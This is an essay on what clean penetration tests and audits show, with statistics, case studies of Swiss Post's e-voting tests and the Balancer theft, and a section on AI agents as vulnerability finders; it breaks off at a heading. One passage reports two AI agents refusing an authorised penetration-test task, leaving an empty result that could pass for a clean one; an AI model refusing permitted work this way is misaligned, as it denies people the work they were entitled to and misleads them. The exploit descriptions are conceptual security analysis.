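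**No flaw exists.** Supporting this claim requires a reason to think the target might be flawless, and tests with a good chance of revealing every kind of flaw it could have. There may be such a reason for a small, simple program whose developers checked it thoroughly. A mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and depends on assumptions about what attackers can do. If the claim is true, it holds however long the program runs and whatever inputs an attacker chooses, unless someone changes the program or the conditions it was designed for. Bertolino and Strigini add that testers who want to support the claim can choose the tests that best reveal faults and don't have to imitate ordinary use. A clean penetration test of a large network provides very little support for this claim.

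**No flaw of a listed kind exists.** To support this conclusion, testers need a precise definition of the kind of flaw, a complete list of the places where it could occur, and a method that reliably recognises it. Factory passwords suit this kind of test because a tester can list every machine and try the known passwords on each. If this has a 98% chance of revealing any that remain, a clean result lowers the probability that some remain from 80% to 7%. For other kinds of flaw, the result can depend on the choice of tool. A report based only on the code scanner that missed every injection flaw in OpenMRS would have listed no injection flaws, but it would have been worthless as evidence that none existed.

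Clean tests can support the claim that a searcher with similar skill and effort is unlikely to find a serious flaw. Making this claim doesn't require knowing how many flaws exist, but it does require many tests and a record of who searched, with what tools and access, and for how long. If three testers, drawn at random from the same population, all find nothing serious, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such tester would find something is still 63% (using the exact formula, because the approximation 3/n is useless for so few trials). Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean tests. Even then, if 50 independent attackers each had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

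Software can repeat a search often enough to support such a claim, but people still have to decide how much searching is enough. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much fuzzing to do nor how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

A clean search can set a lower limit on the average cost of finding a serious flaw, but that limit is less than the amount spent, because the searchers may have been unlucky. Suppose every dollar spent has the same small chance of finding a serious flaw. If finding one costs C on average, a search costing S finds nothing with probability e^(−S/C). By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% lower limit on C is about S/3, or $10,000 for a $30,000 search. An unclaimed bug bounty can also support a claim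 about cost, if enough capable people considered the offer. Both kinds of evidence apply only to attackers whose costs are no lower than the searchers'. Someone who already knows the system, or has a tool the testers lacked, may find a flaw for much less.

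## Measuring the test as well as the target

A clean report should reassure an owner more when the testers were more likely to detect any flaws present, but reports rarely state this probability. An owner can estimate it by planting flaws for the testers to find, recording what the testers did, or having a second team repeat the work. Checking the testers' qualifications is cheaper but provides less direct evidence.

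### Seeded flaws

*Seeded flaws* are flaws that the owner plants in a copy of the target without telling the testers what they are or how many there are. The share that the testers find is an estimate of their detection probability. This estimate works even if the testers find no real flaws, unlike one based on the overlap between two testers' findings.

Suppose the owner of the online shop plants ten flaws and the testers find eight. The estimated probability of finding a flaw is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. If the true probability were 44%, the testers would find eight or more flaws only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, they would find eight or fewer about as rarely. Using the 80% estimate, an owner who initially believed there was an 80% chance of a serious flaw would lower that to 44% after a clean report. Across the confidence interval, this figure ranges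 from about 10% to 69%. If the owner planted 100 flaws and the testers found 80, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

The calculation treats each seed as an independent trial. If five of the ten seeds are the same kind of mistake, a tester who knows that mistake may find all five, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one.

When the testers also find real flaws, the seeds give an estimate of the total:

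estimated real flaws = real flaws found × seeds planted / seeds found

In a problem from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total of real faults is therefore 300, which leaves 81 undiscovered. According to the course notes, this estimate holds only if the seeded faults are representative of the real ones. If the seeded faults were twice as easy to find as the real ones, the true total would be about 600, with 381 undiscovered.

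Seeded flaws are probably too easy to find, usually because an engineer with an afternoon to plant ten of them will tend to choose familiar, self-contained mistakes. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers had a 65% chance of detecting the SQL injection but only a 21% chance of detecting the negative-number flaw. An owner who had seeded only SQL injections would have assumed 65% for both. After a clean review, that owner would lower an 80% chance of a negative-number flaw to 58%, when the correct figure is 76%.

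One remedy is to put back real flaws that the owner has already repaired. These are more realistic, but they are still likely to be easier to find than the flaws that remain, because somebody has already found them. The owner can also report results separately for each kind of seeded flaw, which at least shows which kinds the testers missed.

Seeded flaws can also reach users if somebody forgets to remove them, as the hidden entrance in Multics did.

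### Coverage records

A coverage record lists what the testers tried, on which components and for how many hours. It shows where the detection probability was zero, but doesn't give the probability elsewhere. Suppose the shop has ten components that are equally likely to contain a serious flaw, and the testers examined six. If they found 70% of the seeded flaws in those six, their detection probability for the whole shop is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

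The main weakness of such records is that testers can examine a component and still overlook a flaw they know how to find, as Finifter did. A scanner can also send a page thousands of requests without sending the one that would expose its flaw. A record that lists the pages and the techniques tried on each is therefore much more useful than one that lists only the pages.

Testers who write the record from memory may leave out leads they dropped, like the directory server that one tester on the university network meant to investigate later. Automatic logs of commands and requests are more reliable. Some British firms attach logs of their tools' output and of every system they touched, which Knowles and colleagues noted as good practice.

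### Blind repeat tests

In a blind repeat, a second team tests the same version of the target with the same access and time, but without seeing the first team's report. If the first team reported no serious flaws and the second team finds one, the first team missed it. If the second team also finds nothing, the owner has two clean tests, but both teams may have missed the same flaws.

A buyer learns little about the first team's skill from repeating one test, but a large buyer can repeat a random sample of tests. Suppose a bank has second teams repeat 20 randomly chosen tests that produced clean reports, and they find serious flaws in six of the targets. At least 30% of those clean reports missed a serious flaw. If the second teams have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in a target where the first team missed one, the true share is about 50%. The bank would need planted flaws or some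 other evidence to estimate that chance, which will probably be low because flaws that one team has missed tend to be hard to find.

Blind repeats double the cost of each test in the sample, and they fail if the owner changes the target in between. They differ from the "retests" that most of the firms interviewed by Knowles and colleagues offered, usually for an extra fee, in which the firm checks whether the client has repaired the flaws it reported. Such a retest can come back clean even if the original test missed most of the flaws.

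### What examinations measure

Certificates for testers require quite different examinations. According to Knowles and colleagues, the Certified Ethical Hacker examination was entirely multiple choice, so it measured knowledge of terms and techniques. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate had to attack machines in a virtual laboratory. CREST, a British industry body, estimated that candidates would need 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience for the successive levels of its examinations. The last figure is more than five years of full-time work, and candidates specialised in either networks or web applications only at that level.

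Some schemes examine the firm instead. Companies that scan systems for the payment card industry must first assess the industry council's own infrastructure, and must requalify every year. This is close to a seeded test, although the firm knows it is being examined and can send its best people.

No published study seems to have checked whether any of these certificates predicts how many flaws a tester finds in a real target. Knowles and colleagues found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing is. A laboratory examination probably does screen out people who can't exploit a flaw. But candidates know that the machines are vulnerable, as in the exercises where testers' results nested, so the examination is a weaker test of whether they can decide where to look in a large network. A certificate in the relevant specialism gives an owner reason to expect a higher detection probability,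 but nobody can say how much higher.

### Standardising reports before methods

Knowles and colleagues interviewed 32 people from testing firms, 15 clients and nine people from coordinating bodies, two of whom also worked for testing firms. They concluded that the industry's worst problems came at the beginning and end of a job, not during the testing.

At the beginning, clients often could not tell what they were buying, partly because some firms did not exploit flaws by default. Firms complained that clients chose mainly on price. Several public bodies that needed a test to join a government network said that others in their position deliberately narrowed the scope because the scheme penalised them for any problems found. A narrower scope makes a clean report easier to obtain and less informative.

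The final reports varied greatly. Firms described their competitors' reports as "shocking" and "appalling", and one client said reports were often little more than a scanner's output. Firms also scored severity differently, so clients could not compare results between firms or over time. Only nine of the 32 people from testing firms said their reports included a way for the client to reproduce each flaw.

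No firm followed a single published method, and most opposed having one imposed, arguing that techniques change too fast and that they needed to adapt each test to the client. Knowles and colleagues therefore recommended standard names for the types of test, guidelines for reports, and guidelines for auditors who use the results. Another argument for starting with reports is that a standard report would show what each firm did without making their searches more alike. If every firm had to search in the same way, a second firm would add less.

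The study is weaker evidence that current methods are good enough. The researchers knew that testers were hostile to standard methods and chose to focus on other things. The interviews also measured satisfaction rather than how well testers found vulnerabilities. Smaller clients thought most highly of their reports, possibly because they had fewer technical staff who could spot a poor one.

### How official schemes specify effort and skill

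The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. The evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), provides a scale of *attack potential*, which measures how much an attacker would need to carry out a particular attack. Evaluators add up points for five factors.

| Factor | Lowest score | An example | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0: up to a day | 7: up to two months | 19: over six months |
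| Expertise | 0: layman | 6: expert | 8: experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0: public | 3: restricted | 11: critical secrets |
| Access to the product | 0: unlimited | 4: under a month | 10: a month or more |
| Equipment | 0: standard | 4: specialised | 9: several custom-made types |

The example attack scores 24, which is in the range for high attack potential (20 to 24). A product vulnerable to it would fail the top level of vulnerability testing, where it must resist every attack that scores below 25. The product could still pass the next level down, where the threshold is 20.

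A pass is therefore a claim about an attacker's effort, which is more realistic than a claim that no flaw exists. But evaluators can only score attacks that somebody has thought of. The manual also says the point values are "not mathematically proven" and that several flaws together may be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, lists software-only evaluations and multi-part attacks among the areas that still need work.

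The manual requires evaluators to describe their penetration tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to outline how much testing they did. They must also list *residual vulnerabilities*, which are flaws exploitable only by an attacker stronger than the chosen level assumes. Repeating the listed tests is easier than repeating the search that led to them. According to the manual, when evaluators notice possible flaws during other work, the process depends on their experience and is not reproducible. A second evaluator could rerun every test successfully and still not think of a test that the first had missed. The 2022 edition is still current, with corrections from Common Criteria (2025).

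European rules for smartcards also set how much effort evaluators should spend. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level, and evaluators must justify any departure. It defines an expert as someone who can devise or adapt attacks, or operate especially complex equipment, and a proficient attacker as someone who can follow existing procedures. It also scores devising an attack separately from repeating it, because a published script can make repeating it much easier.

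A European standard, EN 17640, fixes the evaluators' time in advance. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) includes defined skill levels and estimated units of work for each task.

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) sets out what testers should report about red-team exercises at financial firms. They must describe anything that limited the test and any help the firm gave them, such as access to the internal network. They must also mark each planned technique as a success, a failure or not tried, and include a log of their significant actions. If they did not reach an objective, they should comment on which defences would have had to fail for them to succeed.

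The "not tried" mark is especially useful for a null result, because it separates defences that withstood an attack from those that nobody attacked. But the template has no field for the hours worked or the testers' qualifications. In CBEST, a related scheme for important financial institutions, the Bank of England controls testers' skill through accreditation. Its 2024 guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, requires accredited firms and names a certified attack manager as a main point of contact.

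These rules make a test easier to judge, but none of them gives a detection probability. Three person-months of expert work is a good sign, but only planted flaws, repeat tests or later discoveries can show what share of flaws such work finds.

### What a clean report must state

A reader needs the following to draw any conclusion from a clean report:

- the version and configuration of the target, and the dates of the test
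- the kinds of flaw the testers looked for, and how serious a flaw had to be to count
- the components they examined, the hours they spent on each, and the components they left out
- the techniques that they tried without success, and any that they planned but did not try
- the number of testers, their relevant experience, their tools, and the access and help they received
- minor findings and leads they did not resolve
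- any measurement of their detection probability, including how the owner chose the seeds

If nobody has measured the detection probability, the report should say so. The reader can then make a rough estimate from the other items.

A weak statement for the online shop would be:

> We carried out a comprehensive penetration test of the shop and found no critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. The shop is secure.

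A strong one would be:

> From 2 to 13 March 2026, two testers with experience of payment systems spent 120 hours on version 4.2 of the shop. They had the source code and an account in every user group. They spent 50 hours on permissions, 40 on payments and 30 on input handling, and did not test the mobile app. They found no flaw that would let a customer read other customers' data or take money. The owner had copied ten flaws from past incidents and planted them without the testers' knowledge. The testers found eight, and both flaws they missed involved simultaneous requests. An appendix lists four minor findings, one unexplained error message and all the techniques they tried.

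After reading the second statement, the owner could reasonably worry less about customers opening each other's invoices, but should worry almost as much as before about two simultaneous refund requests both being paid, and just as much about flaws in the mobile app.

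## Clean reports checked against later findings

Later discoveries can show what a clean report missed, but outsiders can rarely compare the two, because most test reports are confidential. Two exceptions are Switzerland's online voting system, which by law has public tests and public source code, and Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes its auditors' reports.

### The Swiss Post test of 2019

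In 2019, Swiss Post, the national postal service, was preparing a new voting system for the cantons (Swiss regions). Federal law already required certification and published source code. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the authorities added a public test so that many people could attack the system before its first use. Swiss Post published the code on 7 February, and the test ran from 25 February to 24 March, with rewards of up to 50,000 francs for finding a way to manipulate votes without detection.

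About 3,200 people took part in a test of Swiss Post's online voting system and submitted 173 findings, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest class, and nobody broke into the system or changed a vote. However, the number of participants overstates the effort, because only 822 of them requested voting cards and 80 submitted anything, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

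Meanwhile, people reading the source code sent in 84 findings, three of them critical. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described one of the critical flaws on 12 March, while the public test was still running.

The flaw affected the system's protection against its own operators. Before the count, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes and re-encrypt them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could swap votes, so each server must produce a mathematical proof that the votes coming out match those that went in.

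The proof relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes certain numbers in advance and must not be able to change them later. In simplified form, it commits to a number a by publishing:

commitment = H^r × G^a

Here r is a random number that hides a, while H and G are public. The commitment is secure only if nobody knows the power e for which G = H^e. Anyone who knows e can pretend that the envelope contained a different number b by revealing r + e × (a − b) instead of r, because the commitment comes out the same.

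In Swiss Post's code, each server created its own H and G by raising a known number to random powers. A dishonest operator could keep those powers, work out e and forge a proof. Lewis, Pereira and Teague demonstrated this with four votes, for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7. The votes came out as 2, 3, 3 and 7, which changed the winner, and the forged proof still passed the check. To choose which votes to change, the operator also needed either secret values from voters' computers or a particular numbering of the candidates.

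Attacks on the running service could hardly have revealed this flaw, because participants attacked from outside and only someone in control of a shuffling server could exploit it. SCRT, the company that moderated the test, acknowledged that participants had very little opportunity to corrupt votes on the servers because they could not reach the servers directly. Observing the service would not have helped either, since an honest server works correctly despite the flaw and a dishonest one produces a proof that looks valid.

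Cryptographers who read the code had a much better chance of finding the flaw. Lewis and colleagues published it less than five weeks after the code's release, and researchers in Norway and Bern found it independently. Scytl, the software's supplier, had a formal proof of the system's security, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound.

*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes several other attacks. In one, a dishonest voting program submits a nonsense vote but still obtains the confirmation codes the voter expects. A participant could in principle have tried this through the website, but would probably have had to find the mistake in the code first. One of the flaws was also in an older system that four cantons had used since 2016 and that was certified for up to half of their voters. Swiss Post withdrew electronic voting from the 19 May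 ballot, but ruled out past manipulation because the error would have produced invalid votes that showed up in the count.

The public test therefore supported only a narrow version of one of the four claims a clean report might support: that outsiders with similar skill and four weeks to try were unlikely to break in through the website. It provided almost no evidence for the new design's main promise, that insiders could not alter a result.

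### Five years of tests on the redesigned system

Swiss Post published the code of a redesigned system in 2021 and has held a public test every year since 2022. Shortly before the 2026 test, it announced that it had paid hackers about €246,000 since the system's bounty programme began, and that nobody had found a critical flaw. The table compares the 2019 test with the three most recent.

| Year | Days | Visitors | Reports | Confirmed flaws | Most serious |
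|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | About 3,200 registered people | 173 | 16 | "Best practice" |
| 2024 | 17 | 6,923 IP addresses | 4 | 1 | Low |
| 2025 | 28 | 2,600 IP addresses | 26 | None | None |
| 2026 | 19 | 5,479 IP addresses | 85 | 6 | High |

The 2024 result is weak evidence of security because there is little sign of skilled effort. The *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) counts about 9,500 attacks, but it identifies attacks by the error codes that requests received, and an automated scanner can generate thousands of errors in minutes. Only 146 addresses made more than 50 requests to the voting server. The one confirmed flaw was that sending different votes for the same voting card at the same time could leave the card in an inconsistent state.

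In 2025 there were more reports but no confirmed flaws. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) classifies 16 of the 26 reports as informative, and one of these earned €500 for prompting a clearer specification. None concerned the source code or the cryptography, so the test again supported little more than a claim about the website.

Other searches around the same time did find problems. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.4.5.1 / 1.4.5.2* (2025), a report on a commissioned test that was published during the public test, lists a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the machine. The flaw was in a component built with Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, so visitors to the voting website probably could not have reached it. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists five accepted reports about the source code,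 alongside 84 rejected ones.

The 2026 test produced the most serious findings so far. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports six flaws, one of high severity, one medium and four low. The high-severity flaw could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger votes already cast. Swiss Post had also given 20 selected testers more ways to examine the system in detail.

The larger crowd alone probably does not explain the rise. There were about twice as many IP addresses as in 2025, but fewer than in 2024, when only four reports arrived. AI tools that make reports easier to write might explain some of the 79 unconfirmed reports, but would not by themselves explain the discovery of six real flaws. The wider access is a more plausible cause, although Dauner does not say whether the 20 selected testers found any of the six.

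The system had also changed. The commissioned test in August 2025 covered versions 1.4.5.1 and 1.4.5.2, while Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2* (2026) describes a March test of a later version. Its testers had 15 days and inside information, and they rated the risk from attackers, with or without a voting card, at the lowest possible level. If the high-severity flaw was already in that version and such an attacker could use it, the testers missed it. Swiss Post could distinguish between the explanations by checking which of the six flaws were in the versions tested in 2025 and publishing who found each one. Without that information, the rise is not good evidence that the system became less secure.

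### The Balancer theft

Balancer is a decentralised finance (DeFi) service made up of *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that automatically hold and exchange digital money. Such projects usually hire firms to review, or audit, their code before launch. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites an estimate of about $128 million.

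The cause was a rounding error. Some of Balancer's pools of money adjusted each amount by an exchange rate and then always rounded down, even when this favoured the customer. In the theft, 17 units at a rate of about 1.058 should have counted as 17.99, but the program counted 17. The loss is negligible for ordinary sums, which run to many millions of units. The attackers first drained the pools to very low balances, where a fraction of a unit mattered, and then repeated the trade many times within one transaction.

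Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, note that four firms had reviewed Balancer's code, each with a different scope. Balancer's own list shows 11 audits, but one of the four firms, ABDK, reviewed only an unrelated component. The table shows the audits of the pools, based on Balancer's list and the firms' accounts.

| Firm | Date | Pools reviewed | Relation to the flaw |
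|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | February to March 2021 | Original stable pool | The flaw did not exist yet |
| Trail of Bits | April 2021 | Original stable pool | The flaw did not exist yet |
| OpenZeppelin | August to September 2021 | Changes to the stable pool | The faulty pools were outside the scope |
| Trail of Bits | October 2021 | Linear pool and an early version of the composable stable pool | Reported a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
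| Certora | June to September 2022 | Composable stable pool | Did not find the flaw |
| Trail of Bits | September 2022 | Composable stable pool, without its mathematics library | Did not find the flaw |

The thieves mainly attacked the composable stable pool. Only Certora and Trail of Bits had reviewed it, so calling it "audited by four firms" overstates the scrutiny it received.

The 2021 report was not entirely clean. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the thieves used a vulnerability the firm had reported in October 2021. The firm's auditors could not determine whether anyone could exploit the problem in the linear pools, so they recommended more automated testing. A reader interested only in confirmed serious flaws would have skipped the finding.

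Trail of Bits points out that its 2022 review explicitly excluded the mathematics library. That may not fully explain why the review missed the error, since Brener and colleagues trace the error to the step that adjusts amounts by the exchange rate, and part of that step was in the pool's own code.

Certora had used both manual review and mathematical proof. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the firm proved, among other things, that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets. That property held, but it did not limit rounding gains from individual trades. Certora now says that two further properties would have exposed the flaw, one of which is that exchanging one token for another and back must never yield a profit.

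Balancer also had a warning in August 2023, when an outsider reported a rounding flaw in related pools. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes an attack with the same main steps as the later theft, draining a pool to almost nothing and then exploiting the rounding repeatedly. Balancer paid $1 million for the report, its largest bounty. A similar flaw remained for another two years, and thieves used it to take over a hundred times that amount. An unclaimed bounty would therefore have been poor evidence that no criminal could find a profitable attack.

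### How often audited code fails

Balancer is well known because it failed. Audited projects that nobody robs don't get investigated in this way, so a collection of failures, however long, can show how audits fail but can't be used to work out how often they do.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) counts 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, 105 of them (48%) from projects with at least one public audit. That figure is weak evidence about the value of audits without the share of all projects that had been audited. *SoK* (2022), an older survey of DeFi attacks, gives that share for 776 projects up to April 2022.

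| Projects | Total | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Unaudited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |

Audited projects made up 41% of the victims in this sample, but 73% of all projects. The survey's conclusion that an audit can cut the risk of attack by a factor of four is too strong, because these raw rates do not account for other differences between audited and unaudited projects. For example, careful developers may be more likely to buy audits, and would probably write safer code even without them.

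Selection can also make audits look harmful. Suppose an audit halves the risk of theft, but the projects that buy audits hold more money and would face a 12% risk without one, compared with 4% for the rest. Thieves would then rob 6% of the audited projects and only 4% of the others.

In *Auditing Smart Contracts*, Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Before adjustment, attackers hit audited projects more often than unaudited ones. They then compared similar projects and used outside events, such as an FBI warning about DeFi thefts, to separate the effect of audits from the reasons projects bought them. After these adjustments, bug bounties and audits by leading firms were reliably associated with a lower risk, but simply having an audit was not.

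Even this is not firm evidence of causation, and Landsman and colleagues acknowledge that no study of this kind can fully remove the selection problem. They identify leading firms by visibility and market share, which are imperfect measures of skill. None of the six firms they name as examples audited Balancer.

An audited project can also fail through something the auditors never examined. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, studied 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found earlier public audits for 68 of the projects. In 46 of these cases, the attack used something outside the scope of every audit, such as a stolen key or a script on the project's website. In 20, the attack used something within the scope of at least one audit, and in the other two the evidence was unclear. The relevant audits for those 20 cases were between 3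 and 56 months old, with a median of 18.

Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that extend beyond the agreed scope, so they have a commercial interest in this result. Only one person classified each case, and no one else checked the classification. But Beyer's data also support the result. Stolen keys and deception of staff or users caused about 44% of losses, and an ordinary code audit covers neither.

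The 20 in-scope failures are the closest figure here to a count of flaws that auditors missed, but the dataset does not include the number of audited projects that avoided attack, so their failure rate is unknown. Twenty failures in half a year would be 4% of 500 operating audited projects, or 0.4% of 5,000.

A proper base rate would require a list of every audited component, with its version, the audit's scope and effort, and whether the final report still listed serious problems. Researchers would then follow all the components for the same length of time and count the serious flaws that had been present during the audit. No published study seems to have done this for smart contracts or for ordinary penetration tests, where confidential reports make it even harder.

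Counting only thefts would also understate how often auditors miss flaws, since attackers do not exploit every flaw. Beyer cites a study of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Some of the warnings were presumably false, but others may have identified real flaws that nobody had exploited, perhaps because the contracts held too little money to be worth attacking.

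## AI agents as testers

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results. Unlike a person, it can attack the same target many times with no memory of earlier attempts. The share of runs in which it finds a known flaw is a direct estimate of its probability of finding that flaw.

### Counting hits on one known flaw

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, gives such a count in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). He had found a flaw by hand in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. The code could keep using memory after releasing it, which is one kind of *memory-safety flaw*. Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it which kind of flaw to look for, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports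 as false positives, although these figures add up to 102.

He also tried two older models from Anthropic, and then gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead. If runs are independent and each has probability p of finding the flaw, the equation behind the rule of three also gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 95% confidence interval on the hit rate.

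| Model and code supplied | Hits in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 36 | 19 to 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 99 | 34 to about 480 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 299 | 54 to about 12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | Unknown | 82 or more |

A single clean run was therefore almost no evidence that the flaw was absent. Suppose o3 raises false alarms as often on sound code as on the flawed code, and so answers "no bug" on sound code 72% of the time. One such answer would multiply the odds that the flaw is present by 66/72, which lowers an 80% chance to 79%.

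Repeating the run solves this problem but creates more work, because 36 runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. With the larger amount of code, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about one to fifty.

These rates apply to one flaw, and Heelan had told o3 what kind of flaw to look for. Other flaws can be far easier to find, like those that models in Snyk's benchmark usually found in all five scans. In the 12,000-line runs, o3 also found a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, even though it found the flaw he was counting in only one of them.

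### Several agents on one network

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents, including one they built called ARTEMIS, on the university network that ten professionals had tested. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other model instances, and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before submitting it. The researchers scored the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run, adding up points for the difficulty and severity of its valid findings. All the models date from 2025.

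| Agent | Model | Findings | Valid | Score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixture from three companies | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | None |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | None |

The two ARTEMIS configurations submitted the same number of findings, but their lists had little in common. Judging by their titles, the only valid findings both reported were open file shares and management systems with default passwords.

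GPT-5 ranked in the middle or at the bottom depending on the software around it. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same models and did not refuse. An owner who saw only the empty list of findings could have mistaken a refusal for a clean result.

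The software running the model made little difference on Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. The software seems to matter more on a large network, where an agent has to decide where to look and keep track of its work for hours.

Lin and colleagues scored only one run of each combination, so some of the differences may be luck. The $2,000 fee for one professional would have covered six more 16-hour runs of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which cost $291 each. The mixed version cost $944.

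### What the agents missed and the people abandoned

Both ARTEMIS configurations missed the TinyPilot flaw that eight of the ten professionals reported, because the agent struggled with graphical web interfaces. The GPT-5 version instead reported two minor misconfigurations on TinyPilot and moved on. Trouble with these interfaces also caused false positives. For example, ARTEMIS mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login.

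The same reliance on text commands helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. An old Dell server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and got in. People and the agent each struggled with some flaws that the other found easy, which favours a mixed team.

To test whether ARTEMIS could find flaws it had missed, Lin and colleagues chose four that the professionals had reported. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours per flaw at each of five hint levels, the weakest of which identified only the machine. It found each flaw at least once. The researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising signs of a flaw, not exploiting one.

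Stronger hints did not steadily improve the results. The agent found one flaw with the strongest hint and the third strongest, but not with the second strongest. This may be chance, since there was only one attempt at each level. The agent also tended to miss the intended flaw when it submitted more findings, probably because it moved on after finding something else on the same machine.

### Old flaws in heavily tested code

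By April 2026, AI agents were finding flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model the company had just given to selected organisations. The researchers gave each agent a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. They assigned each agent a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain interesting flaws.

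A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. It had therefore gone unreported through most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The agents examined different files, so one success in a thousand runs is not a detection probability in Heelan's sense. Only repeated runs on the same file would show how reliably the model finds that flaw.

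An AI system found several flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, over several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. One flaw was 16 years old, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. It depends on a condition that real videos never come near, which may explain why random testing didn't find it. Another AI system, from AISLE, found 12 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* reports that some date back to 1998.

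Earlier searches evidently had a very low chance of finding these particular flaws, though their clean results may still have ruled out many easier ones. Famous discoveries are also a selected sample. For a broader sample, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades and took full control of ten programs, so more than 90% of the runs produced no crash. Anthropic's previous models caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next, and never took full control.

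Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, so outside evidence is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public record up to June. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on searches for flaws had also risen sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. Its successor, Mythos 5, came out that June and did modestly better on cybersecurity benchmarks.

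Small numbers of runs also make models hard to compare. Epoch AI cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a particular simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%.

### A near-clean scan of curl

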